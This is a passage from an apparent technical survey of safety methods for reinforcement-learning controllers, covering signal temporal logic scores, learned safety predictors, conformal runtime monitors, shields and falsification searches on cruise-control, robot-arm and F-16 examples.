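|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Stacking a cube | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Balancing a ball | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Catching a ball | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen safe pair a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.98 across both kinds of controller.

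The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without the class balance. In the noisy runs of the PPO ball-balancing controller, 79 per cent succeeded, so a program that called every action safe would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for the network. For catching a ball with TRPO, the same program would be right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the network.

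Wang and colleagues used 70 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing, but they don't say whether they kept all the pairs from each run in the same part. If pairs from one run were in both the training and the test data, the network could have classified a test pair correctly because it had trained on a near-identical one, and the reported accuracy would be too high. Anyone repeating the method could avoid this by dividing the data by run.

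MORTAR repairs an unsafe action by using the gradient of the predicted score to adjust it up to three times, stopping once the prediction is acceptable. Limits keep the new action close to those in the training data, and a ceiling on the predicted score discourages excessive caution, which could prevent the robot from finishing its task. The search method comes from work on adversarial inputs, which fool a network, so an action that raises the predicted score isn't necessarily safer.

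The repairs helped a little. Wang and colleagues compared success rates with and without repair in 16 combinations of task, controller and tolerance. The rate rose in ten, stayed the same in five and fell in one. The largest gain was in balancing a ball with the PPO controller under the strict tolerance, where the rate rose from 21 to 29 per cent. For inserting a peg, it rose from 82 to 86 per cent with PPO and from 92 to 98 per cent with TRPO.

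The one decrease in success rate is doubtful. In the paper's main results, the success rate for balancing a ball with TRPO under the standard tolerance falls from 1.00 to 0.93 after repair, but the comparison of search methods lists 1.00 for the same repair. The paper also reports that MORTAR achieved the highest success rate on every task under the standard tolerances, which is consistent only with the 1.00 figure.

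An average step took 8.8 milliseconds to compute instead of 7.5, well within the 16.7 milliseconds available to a controller that acts 60 times a second. Nelder–Mead, a traditional search method, took 28.1 milliseconds with up to 100 iterations.

Wang and colleagues define safety as success at the task. To reach a point, the robot's finger must eventually come close enough to the target. An arm can meet this requirement even if it hits a bystander on the way, and it violates the requirement if it stops harmlessly short. The results therefore support the claim that a network can learn to predict an STL score, but they provide little evidence about preventing harm.

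### One score for every step

With a recovery deadline of 2 s instead of 3 s, the cruise-control run scores −3 m on Requirement 2. Copying the run's score to every reading assigns −3 m even to the reading at 0 s, when the gap is 30 m and nothing is wrong.

That label makes some sense as a forecast. If ten drives pass through a similar state with a 30 m gap, and nine of them score +1 while one scores −3, a network trained to minimise squared error will tend to predict the average, +0.6. This estimates how drives from that state usually end, which is useful to a program that has to warn early, but it doesn't show that the action at 0 s was a mistake. The average also describes the controller with noise, which fails more often than the controller the tester wants to judge.

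For steps after the violation, the copied score describes a past event and no longer predicts a future one. At 7 s the gap is 21 m and growing, but the reading is still labelled −3 because of the earlier violation. A network whose only inputs are the current state and action has no information about that violation, so it learns that a comfortable gap is sometimes dangerous.

The same difficulty arises in training. In *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward computed from a whole run affects every state in it, which can make training unstable or keep it from converging.

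### Short windows and causation monitoring

A simple remedy is to score only a short stretch of the run. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this at each step, using a window that covers the most recent part of the trajectory and is the same length as the formula's horizon. For the cruise-control example, the tester has to leave out the outer "always" and keep the rule inside it, that a gap under 15 m must return to 15 m within 2 s. The horizon is then 2 s, so each window contains three readings. With the outer "always", the horizon would be 6 s and each window would cover most of the run.

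The window that ends at 5 s contains gaps of 12, 9 and 11 m and scores −3. All the other windows have positive scores, so the harmless start of the drive is no longer labelled unsafe. The method works well when a requirement is one short rule that applies throughout the run. If a requirement has several rules with different deadlines, each rule needs its own window.

Causation monitoring works from the structure of the formula, so nobody has to choose windows. Zhang, An and colleagues developed it in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) to fix a problem with ordinary monitors. These monitors report the range of final scores still possible, and the top of that range can never rise. In one of the paper's examples, a car's speed has to stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed exceeds the limit at time 20, and by time 30 the highest possible score has dropped to −5.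 That score stays at −5, although the first violation ends at 35 and a second lasts from 40 to 45.

Zhang and colleagues instead check whether the values at each moment contribute to the violation. Their program goes through the formula and collects the predicates and times responsible. For a violated "always", it collects the causes from every moment when the inner formula fails. For a violated "and", it collects them from each part that fails. An "or" is violated only when both parts fail, so the program collects the causes of both.

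Another example requires a car to decelerate within 5 time units whenever its speed is above 10. The speed passes 10 at time 20, but the car keeps accelerating until time 30. The violation becomes certain at time 25. By time 30, the causes are the speed readings from 20 to 25 and the acceleration readings from 20 to 30. Once the car slows down, the new readings add no causes, and the monitor marks them as irrelevant.

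A second version of the monitor returns a number, the causation distance, which measures how far the current reading is from contributing to a violation. It is negative if the reading does contribute. The table compares all these labels for the cruise-control run with the 2 s deadline. As before, the radar can report gaps of up to 100 m, so the highest possible margin is 85 m.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
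|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 30 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Copied score of the run | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Score of the last 2 s | | | 15 | 9 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| Highest final score still possible | 85 | 85 | 15 | 9 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Causation distance | 85 | 85 | 15 | 9 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 85 |

The ordinary monitor stays at −3 after 5 s, but the causation distance rises again when the gap recovers. It returns to 85 at 7 s, because Requirement 2 applies only to short gaps up to 4 s and the last of their deadlines has passed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the highest possible score always equals the smallest causation distance so far, so no information is lost.

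While the car is driving, only the reading at 5 s gets a negative number, because until then the gap could still have recovered in time. After the run, the list of causes contains the readings at 3, 4 and 5 s. For training data, the longer list is probably the better label, because it covers the whole period when the gap was too short.

However, "cause" here means only the readings that make the formula false, which may come well after the action that led to them. By 5 s the car is already dropping back. If the policy made a mistake, it was probably between 0 and 2 s, when the car closed in by 6 or 7 m each second without braking hard enough. None of the labels in the last three rows marks those readings as unsafe.

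### Learning which steps lead to violations

TraCeS, a method by Low and colleagues, is designed to find such steps by comparing many runs. It needs no formula, cost function or limit, only labels marking runs as acceptable or unacceptable. Its main assumption is that a violation can't be undone, so once part of a run is unacceptable, everything that includes that part is too.

A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, reads the states and actions in order. At each step k it produces a factor f_k between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that no violation has occurred by step t is the product of the factors up to then:

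$$P_t = f_0 \times f_1 \times \dots \times f_t$$

A factor close to 1 means that the step adds almost nothing to the evidence of a violation, and a small factor means that it makes a violation much more likely. With made-up factors, the cruise-control run might look like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
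| Probability of no violation so far | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Training adjusts the network until the products match the labels, which don't identify the dangerous steps. Many acceptable drives start with a 30 m gap, so a small factor there would make the predictions for those drives wrong. The factor therefore stays close to 1, even in a drive that ends badly. If closing in fast at 17 m occurs mostly in rejected drives, the network can give it a small factor before the gap becomes too short.

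To train a policy, Low and colleagues turn each factor into a cost, −log f. In the table, the step at 5 s has a cost of 0.92, the step at 0 s has a cost of 0, and the whole run has a cost of about 2.2. If the target is for at least 90 per cent of runs to be acceptable, the average cost per run is limited to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit is somewhat stricter than the target because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Meeting the limit guarantees the target only as far as the network's predictions are correct.

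The policy changes during training, so the network needs new labels from time to time. For labelling, TraCeS selects the runs whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled runs, policies trained this way met the limit on all 12 test tasks. When Low and colleagues chose the runs at random instead, the policies exceeded it on two tasks.

In the main tests, which used more labels, the average cost was again below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler network that learned a cost for each step and a single limit achieved this on five, usually with more labelled runs. An average below the limit can still include runs above it. On one task the average was 24.7, so many runs may well have exceeded 25. Safety also reduced performance on some tasks. The Ant policy earned a reward of about 2,885, compared with 3,313 for a standard method that was given the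 true costs and the limit.

Low and colleagues checked the step labels against the true costs, which the network was never given. The learned costs tended to peak around the step where a run crossed the limit, and they were low where the true cost was zero. This shows that the network can locate the crossing, but it is weaker evidence that the network can find an earlier mistake, because the true costs don't mark earlier mistakes.

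In the main tests, a program labelled each run every 20 steps, or every 5 steps on the shorter tasks, with each label covering the run up to that point. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation must lie between steps 21 and 40, so it is much easier to find. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 runs, the policies exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, and on one of these the average cost was 51.

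Low and colleagues made their labels by adding up costs and did not test TraCeS on STL scores, but it should work with them. Once the highest possible score has fallen below zero, it can't become positive again, so the assumption about violations holds. For the cruise-control run with the 2 s deadline, a program could label the drive so far as acceptable at each reading from 0 to 4 s and unacceptable from 5 s on. When a reliable formula exists, causation monitoring is simpler and needs no training. TraCeS is more useful for finding early warning signs, or when the labels come from people.

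In a small test, a person watched runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and marked those in which it fell within 150 steps. Low and colleagues trained each method three times with 100 labelled runs. The person judged the final test runs without knowing which method had produced them. The TraCeS policies stayed upright in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier method and 33 per cent for the simpler network. The standard deviation across the three TraCeS policies was 17 percentage points, so the lead over the earlier method could be due to chance.

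## Predicting the score while the controller is running

A runtime monitor is a program that evaluates or predicts the score while the system is operating. Its warning is useful only if it comes before the violation, but the score of a run isn't final until the run reaches the formula's horizon. With the 2 s recovery deadline, the cruise-control run breaks Requirement 2 at 5 s, when the gap is still only 11 m. The exact range of scores still possible drops below zero only then, too late for a useful warning. To warn at 3 s, when harder braking might still help, the monitor has to predict the score.

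### Forecasting the run or predicting the score

A monitor can forecast the missing readings, add them to the recorded ones and score the result by the usual rules. Alternatively, a network can learn to predict the final score directly from the readings so far.

A good forecast has to account for the policy's reactions. At 3 s the recorded gaps are 30, 24, 17 and 12 m. A forecaster that assumes the car keeps closing in at 5 m/s predicts gaps of 7 m at 4 s and 2 m at 5 s, and therefore a violation of Requirement 1. In the real run the policy braked and the gap never fell below 9 m. Forecasters therefore usually learn from recorded runs of the same policy, often with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

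Even a well-trained forecaster can give scores that are too high. Suppose the next two gaps are equally likely to be 4 m then 12 m, or 12 m then 4 m, depending on when the driver in front brakes. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 8 m for both gaps, which scores +3 m on Requirement 1, even though both possible futures score −1 m.

A network that predicts the score directly, as MORTAR's does, would learn the −1. Luca Bortolussi and his co-authors developed quantitative predictive monitoring (2023), which outputs a range that contains the score with a stated probability. Its network replaces the many simulations a monitor would otherwise run during operation, so the answer comes quickly enough to act on. But a network that predicts the score learns only one formula. If an engineer shortens the recovery deadline from 3 s to 2 s, the network needs retraining, while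 a forecaster of gaps does not.

### The conformal correction

A predicted score is hard to use without knowing how wrong such predictions tend to be. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to compute an error bound that holds with a stated probability. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to STL scores. The method works with any predictor and requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

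Suppose a tester accepts an error rate of 5 per cent and has 99 calibration runs, which the predictor did not see in training. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Stop each run at the same moment, such as 3 s, and predict its final score.
2. Let the run finish and compute its actual score.
3. Subtract the actual score from the predicted one. The result is the overestimate, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
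4. Sort the 99 overestimates and take the 95th smallest as the correction, C.

The 95th is the right choice because of a simple argument about ranks. If a new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 runs. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, and in that case it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration value. In general, with K calibration runs and an error rate δ, the correction is the p-th smallest overestimate, where

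$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual score is no lower than the predicted score minus C.

If C is 0.8 m, the monitor handles two predictions like this:

| Predicted score (m) | Correction (m) | Lower bound (m) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | yes |

The second run may well meet the requirement. The alarm only means that the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance for error.

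A small error rate requires many calibration runs. With too few, p is larger than K, so no calibration value is high enough, the correction is infinite and the monitor always raises the alarm. A 5 per cent error rate requires at least 19 runs, 1 per cent requires 99 and 0.1 per cent requires 999.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over all new runs and all calibration sets that the tester might have drawn. The error rate could therefore be 2 per cent on dry roads and 20 per cent in rain, if rain is rare enough.

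A 5 per cent error rate limits missed violations to 5 per cent of all runs, not 5 per cent of violations, because the monitor misses a violation only when it overestimates the score by more than C. If the policy violates the requirement in only 2 per cent of runs, a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet this limit. The error rate therefore has to be well below the policy's violation rate. At 0.5 per cent, which takes at least 199 calibration runs, the monitor would miss at most a quarter of this policy's violations on average.

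Finally, the calculation applies to one fixed moment. If a monitor checks at 1, 2, 3 and 4 s with a 5 per cent error rate each time, the chance of at least one error could reach 20 per cent. Limiting the error rate to 1.25 per cent per check keeps that chance to at most 5 per cent. C at each check is then the largest overestimate in the 99 runs.

### Tests on an aircraft and a simulated car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next 2 s. They trained an LSTM on 1,520 runs, calibrated it on 5,680 and tested it on 100, allowing an error rate of 5 per cent. The overestimate stayed within the correction in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the expected 95. The monitor never cleared a run that went on to violate the requirement, but neither would a monitor that always raised the alarm, so this result is no evidence about false alarms.

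The other test used two neural-network controllers that had to keep a car in its lane through a long left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator. One was trained to imitate a driver, and the other was trained on expert demonstrations with a mathematical safety condition. After the first 10 s, the car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre, and any deviation of 1.25 or more had to be followed within 5 s by a 5 s period below that level. With 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs per controller, the overestimate stayed within the correction in 92 to 98 of the test runs. Chance could easily explain why the lowest figure is below the target. Across the four combinations of controller and requirement, the monitor cleared four runs that ended in a violation.

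Lindemann and colleagues call this method "direct" because they apply the correction to the score itself, although the method forecasts the trajectory first. Their "indirect" method puts an error band around each forecast reading and computes the lowest score that any trajectory inside the bands could have. For the cruise controller, this second method might show that the gap at 5 s is the one in doubt, which would help in choosing how to respond.

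The bands used in the indirect method need much more data. Keeping the total error rate at 5 per cent over 200 forecast readings means each band may fail in only 0.025 per cent of runs, which takes at least 3,999 calibration runs. The F-16 test had enough runs, but the car test did not, because CARLA runs in real time, which makes collecting data slow. The indirect method also gave more pessimistic scores in the F-16 test.

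### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The ranking argument fails if new runs come from a different source than the calibration runs. A tester might calibrate in a simulator and then put the car on a road, or retrain the policy and keep the old correction. The new overestimates may then tend to be larger than the calibration values, and the tester could not tell from the calculation.

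In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recorded one F-16 flight and made new trajectories by adding random noise to its altitude, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The target was for the overestimate of the score to stay within the correction in 80 per cent of runs. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, this small difference in noise was enough to make the ordinary correction miss the target.

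A robust version of the method, which first appeared in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), reached it. It requires an upper limit, ε, on how much the two sources differ. One suitable measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. For this measure, the formula for p becomes

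$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil$$

In the F-16 example ε was 0.142, so the correction was the 1,885th smallest overestimate instead of the 1,601st. For the cruise controller with 99 runs and a 5 per cent error rate, an ε of 0.03 changes the correction from the 95th smallest overestimate to the 98th. If ε is 0.05 or more, no finite correction exists. The method works only when the difference between the sources is smaller than the error rate, and estimating that difference takes data from the new conditions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly in practice.

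### Unfamiliar conditions and unsafe ones

Another approach is to raise an alarm whenever the system meets conditions unlike those in training, known as out-of-distribution conditions. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that this approach wrongly equates unfamiliar conditions with unsafe ones.

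Lin and colleagues use the example of the cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. For 20 time steps, the pole had to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They trained a small network by reinforcement learning, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass without retraining. For each setting, they averaged three measures over 100 simulations: the reward (one point for each step within the limits), the STL score, and the likelihood of the trajectory, based on the trajectories from training.

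In many settings the likelihood dropped sharply while the STL score remained high, so an alarm based on likelihood would often have gone off while the policy was still working. The policy handled changes in mass, on average, but did worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths.

The STL score was a better guide to the reward than the likelihood was, partly because the reward and the STL requirement use the same limits. The score also mixes degrees with units of distance. The cart's margin never exceeds 2.4, so the angle can't affect the score until it passes 9.6 degrees.

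### A monitor that adjusts its own error allowance

Lin and colleagues then built a monitor that forecasts the next five steps from the last five and corrects the resulting score by adaptive conformal prediction. Instead of assuming a limit on how much conditions change, this method updates its error rate after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

Here e_t is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the correction and 0 otherwise. With the target δ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, each failure lowers δ_t by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. A lower δ_t makes later corrections larger. Nine successes balance one failure, so the long-run failure rate approaches one in ten under any conditions. The monitor detects each failure five steps late, when the actual readings are complete.

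This guarantee applies to an average over time and is weak for short runs. With these settings, the failure rate over T steps can exceed the target by up to 21/T, so it could be as high as 20.5 per cent over 200 steps and 11.4 per cent over 1,500 steps. The failures may also all occur together, for example at one sharp corner.

Larger corrections cause more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues added incremental learning. The monitor saves runs with large prediction errors. A program groups similar runs and trains an extra forecaster for each group. During operation, the monitor picks the forecaster whose training runs most resemble the recent readings.

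They tested the monitor on two reinforcement-learning policies. One steers a simulated F1Tenth car, a small race car, through a square of hallways using 21 LIDAR beams, which measure distances by laser, and has to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls. The other drives on a two-lane race track and has to stay 5.4 m from other vehicles. The table gives results for the hallway car with five LIDAR beams missing, and for the track car with up to five other vehicles, compared with only one in training. "Caught" is the percentage of violations that the monitor predicted, "correct" is the percentage of alarms that were followed by a violation, and "warning" is the average number of steps between alarm and violation, at most five.

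| Correction | Hallway: caught | Correct | Warning | Track: caught | Correct | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 100 | 2.9 | 82 | 71 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary | 56 | 85 | 3.1 | 90 | 67 | 4.5 |
| Robust | 45 | 87 | 2.8 | 77 | 71 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | 56 | 92 | 3.1 | 97 | 54 | 4.9 |
| Adaptive, with incremental learning | 94 | 76 | 4.8 | 98 | 59 | 4.9 |

On the track, the adaptive correction alone caught nearly all violations, but almost half of its alarms were false. In the hallway, it caught no more than the ordinary correction, and only retraining the forecasters made a large difference. The retraining runs had the same missing beams, so the 94 per cent does not show how well the monitor would handle a fault absent from those runs.

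The robust correction's low figures are odd, because with the same data it can't be smaller than the ordinary correction. Its guarantee did not apply anyway, because the new conditions differed from the calibration data by more than the 10 per cent error rate, and no finite correction can cover a difference that large.

The monitor's task was also easier than it would be in real driving, because Lin and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, even when the policy's LIDAR was faulty. A monitor that relied on the same faulty sensor could miss the walls too.

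### A shield for an F-16 policy

A monitor can also be used to choose between actions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* tests this on a policy that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. Each flight lasts 60 s, and under normal conditions the airspeed must stay within 5 per cent of a target during the last 10 s. This requirement is closer to a task goal than a safety limit, since the formula does not cover the first 50 s.

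The study compares three modes. In the first, the PPO-trained policy acts alone. The second adds a filter that limits how fast the throttle can change. The study calls this filter an STL shield, although it computes no score. The third uses a conformal shield, which predicts the airspeed over the next six steps (0.6 s) with a simple linear formula and puts an error band around the prediction. It then chooses a reachable throttle setting that keeps the lowest possible score positive or, if there is none, the one with the highest such score.

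Four scenarios combine harder conditions with stricter requirements. Each cell gives the percentage of 20 flights that met the requirement, followed by the mean score as a fraction of the target speed:

| Scenario | Requirement | Policy alone | With filter | With conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% for 10 s | 100; 0.044 | 100; 0.044 | 100; 0.044 |
| Mild: slower throttle, slight sensor noise | 4% for 8 s | 100; 0.030 | 100; 0.032 | 100; 0.032 |
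| Moderate: limited throttle, more delay or noise | 3% for 6 s | 90; 0.016 | 95; 0.021 | 100; 0.020 |
| Strong: different aerodynamics, limited throttle, more noise and delay, new target speed mid-flight | 2% for 5 s | 60; 0.006 | 75; 0.017 | 95; 0.017 |

In the strong scenario, the conformal shield's lead over the unaided policy is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the filter (19 flights against 15) could be. Because the conditions and the requirement change together, the results don't show how much of the decline each one caused.

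The study reports a mean score of 0.017 for the filter, which can't be right if the scores were computed as described. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, no flight can score above 0.02, so 15 successes and 5 failures can average at most 0.015.

The study also describes its results as a strong probabilistic guarantee when conditions change, but its calibration used only normal flights. The calibration also used an error rate of 30 per cent and measured the error of a single prediction step, whereas the shield repeats that step six times. The 95 per cent is therefore a result from 20 test flights and has not been proven to hold for other flights.

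The shield made the aircraft slower to respond. When the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second under normal conditions, the aircraft settled in 2.3 s with the policy alone, 4.7 s with the filter, and 6.3 s with the conformal shield.

### Predicting safety from camera images

All these monitors need measured quantities such as gaps or speeds. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict safety from camera images alone in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*. Their labels show only whether the system is in a safe state a fixed number of steps later, such as whether a race car is on the track, and are not STL scores. A car that leaves the track at step 40 and returns by step 60 counts as safe at step 60.

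Mao and colleagues compared networks that predict safety directly from images with composite networks, which forecast future images, or compressed versions of them, and then classify the forecast as safe or unsafe. In a simulated race, the best composite network misclassified 18 per cent of unsafe cases as safe when predicting 60 steps ahead, and 36 per cent at 180 steps. For a standard image network that predicted safety directly, the figures were 27 and 54 per cent. On Donkey Cars, small physical cars with a camera, the same two networks were about equally accurate overall.

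Yes-or-no predictions become unreliable so far ahead, so Mao and colleagues also had the networks output a probability of safety and used conformal prediction to bound its error. They grouped similar predictions and compared the average prediction in each group with the share of cases that were actually safe. The bounds held in 96 to 98.5 per cent of cases, against a target of 95. The average bound for the simulated race car was 0.09, so a prediction of 0.90 would mean that the group's chance of being safe was roughly 0.81 to 0.99. Labelling more than 10,000 images by hand for the Donkey Cars took 5 to 10 hours.

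### Warning time and computing cost

Predicting further ahead gives more time to react, but the predictions get worse. In the F-16 test by Lindemann and colleagues, the error bands widened with each further step, and wider bands mean more false alarms. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the response they trigger. Ten alarms for every real danger are acceptable if each one only turns on a dashboard light, but not if each one triggers full braking on a motorway.

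The conformal correction requires almost no computation. A program sorts the errors before the drive, and the monitor subtracts one number from each prediction. Forecasting takes most of the computing time during operation. In the F-16 throttle study, the conformal shield added less than 2 s of computing time in total, but that system has only two state variables and one action, and the added time may be much higher for larger systems. Incremental learning adds the most computation. For the hallway car, Lin and colleagues retrained the forecasters for 2,000 to 4,000 passes through the data, compared with 55 for the original.

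### After the alarm

An alarm can alert a driver, slow the car, replace a single action or hand control to a simpler backup controller. The alarm prevents a violation only if the response works in the time that remains. A car travelling at 27 m/s covers 54 m in 2 s, but needs about 61 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If a monitor predicts a collision with a stationary obstacle 2 s ahead and the brakes respond immediately, the car still hits the obstacle at 9 m/s.

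The backup controller can also fail or cause a different accident, such as a rear-end collision after a false alarm. When no throttle setting keeps the worst-case score positive, the F-16 shield can only choose the least bad one.

The correction is calibrated on runs in which the policy acts alone, but once the monitor starts to brake, the readings that follow come from a different controller. Braking also makes it impossible to tell whether an alarm was correct, because a run without a violation may mean that the braking worked or that there was never any danger. A tester should therefore first measure missed violations and false alarms with interventions switched off, then switch them on and score new runs of the policy, monitor and backup controller together, since that combination will be on the road.

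## Searching for unsafe behaviour by minimising the score

A runtime monitor can only warn about the drive in progress. Before a policy goes on the road, a tester can look for failures by searching for inputs or starting conditions that make the robustness score negative. This search is called falsification. It requires a simulator that can run the policy many times, but no access to the neural network's internals.

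### Why random tests rarely find a failure

Ordinary test drives of a good policy rarely include a failure. If a policy violates a requirement in 1 of every 10,000 drives, 1,000 random drives have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a violation.

Many failures also need several unusual things to happen together. For example, to break ARCH-COMP's speed limit of 120 in the first 20 s, the automatic-gearbox car needs plenty of throttle and little braking throughout. In one of the competition's two input formats, the throttle and the brake can each change every 5 s, so eight numbers determine the first 20 s. If each number had to lie in the most extreme fifth of its range, only about 1 random test in 390,000 would qualify. Khandait and colleagues report that random search never broke the limit in the 2026 competition, in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each.

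A search program can use the graded score to choose which inputs to try next. With a limit of 120, a drive that peaks at 110 scores +10 and one that peaks at 60 scores +60, so the program can try inputs similar to those from the first drive, which came closer to the limit.

### The search loop

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, describe the basic loop. With the preparation before it and the check after it, the procedure is:

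1. Describe the input by a few numbers. The acceleration of the car ahead has a value at every moment, which is too many to search. The tester therefore chooses control points, such as one value every 5 s, and a rule for the time between them, such as holding each value constant. Starting conditions, such as the initial gap, can be further numbers.
2. Simulate the system with this input.
3. Compute the robustness score of the trajectory.
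4. If the score is negative, stop and save the input. Otherwise, pass the score to an optimiser, which proposes the next input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a violation turns up or the budget runs out.
6. Replay any failure with the same random seed, and score it with a second program.

The control points limit what the search can find. With one value every 5 s, no test contains a car that brakes for 2 s and then speeds up again. More control points allow more kinds of behaviour, but they also give the optimiser more numbers to choose.

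Optimisers differ in how they use past scores. Simulated annealing, which Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, build into their search tool, makes a small random change to the current input. It always keeps a change that lowers the score. If a change raises the score by Δ, it keeps the change with probability

$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where T, the "temperature", falls during the search. At T = 2, a change that raises the score by 1 m has a 61 per cent chance of surviving. At T = 0.2 the chance is below 1 per cent. Early in the search, the program can therefore leave a region where every small change makes the score worse but a lower score exists elsewhere.

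CMA-ES, another common method, samples a batch of inputs from a normal distribution centred on its current best estimate, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and picks an input whose predicted score is either low or very uncertain.

### A search on the cruise controller

Suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s, 30 m apart. The car ahead brakes at b m/s² for 3 s and then holds its speed. The policy controls the car behind, which does nothing for the first second, then brakes at 5 m/s² until the two speeds match. The search covers values of b from 0 to 8. The specification is Requirement 1, that the gap stays at least 5 m for 7 s.

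For a policy this simple, a person can calculate the score. If b is at least 3.4, it is

$$\rho = 25 + 1.5\,b - 0.9\,b^2$$

The optimiser doesn't know this formula, and for a neural network nobody would. It only receives one score after each simulation. In this example, it draws a straight line through the last two scores and tests the point where the line reaches zero:

| Run | Braking of the car ahead (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Score (m) |
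|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 21.6 | +16.6 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 15.0 | +10.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.7 | −3.3 |

The score fell by 6.6 m between the first two runs, so the line reaches zero at 5 + 10/6.6, or about 6.5, and the third run is a violation. A yes-or-no check would have returned "pass" for both of the first two runs, without indicating which direction to search.

In two more runs, braking at 6.0 m/s² scores +1.6 m and braking at 6.2 m/s² scores −0.3 m, so the failure starts between these two rates. Many cars can brake harder than 6.2 m/s² on a dry road, so this failure could happen in traffic.

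With a single number to choose, the tester could have tried every value in steps of 0.1, but this becomes impractical when there are many numbers. The competition's model of five cars in a line has two inputs, throttle and brake, with 20 control points each. Trying only ten values for each of these 40 numbers would take 10⁴⁰ simulations.

### Early results on learned policies

Researchers had developed these searches for hand-designed controllers, and in 2022 it was still unclear how well they worked on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues collected nine control systems from seven industrial domains, including driving, aerospace, chemical reactors and power generation. They trained policies for each system and compared them with its existing controller. After 100 random simulations per controller, every system had at least one controller that had never violated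 the system's main safety requirement. Random simulation could not distinguish between these controllers any further, so the researchers used falsification.

One of the systems was adaptive cruise control. The search chose the acceleration of the car ahead, and the car behind had to keep a safe distance for 50 s. The hand-designed controller predicted the motion of both cars to choose its acceleration. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are the reinforcement-learning algorithms that produced the three policies. Each search method had 30 trials of up to 300 simulations, and the table shows how many trials found a violation:

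| Search method | Hand-designed | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | 3 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| CMA-ES | 16 | 0 | 16 | 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The TD3 policy was the easiest to make fail, but simulated annealing found no failures in it. The DDPG policy failed in 2 of 120 trials, which is enough to show that it can violate the requirement. These counts measure how often a search succeeded, not how often the policy would fail on a road, because the search deliberately looks for bad conditions.

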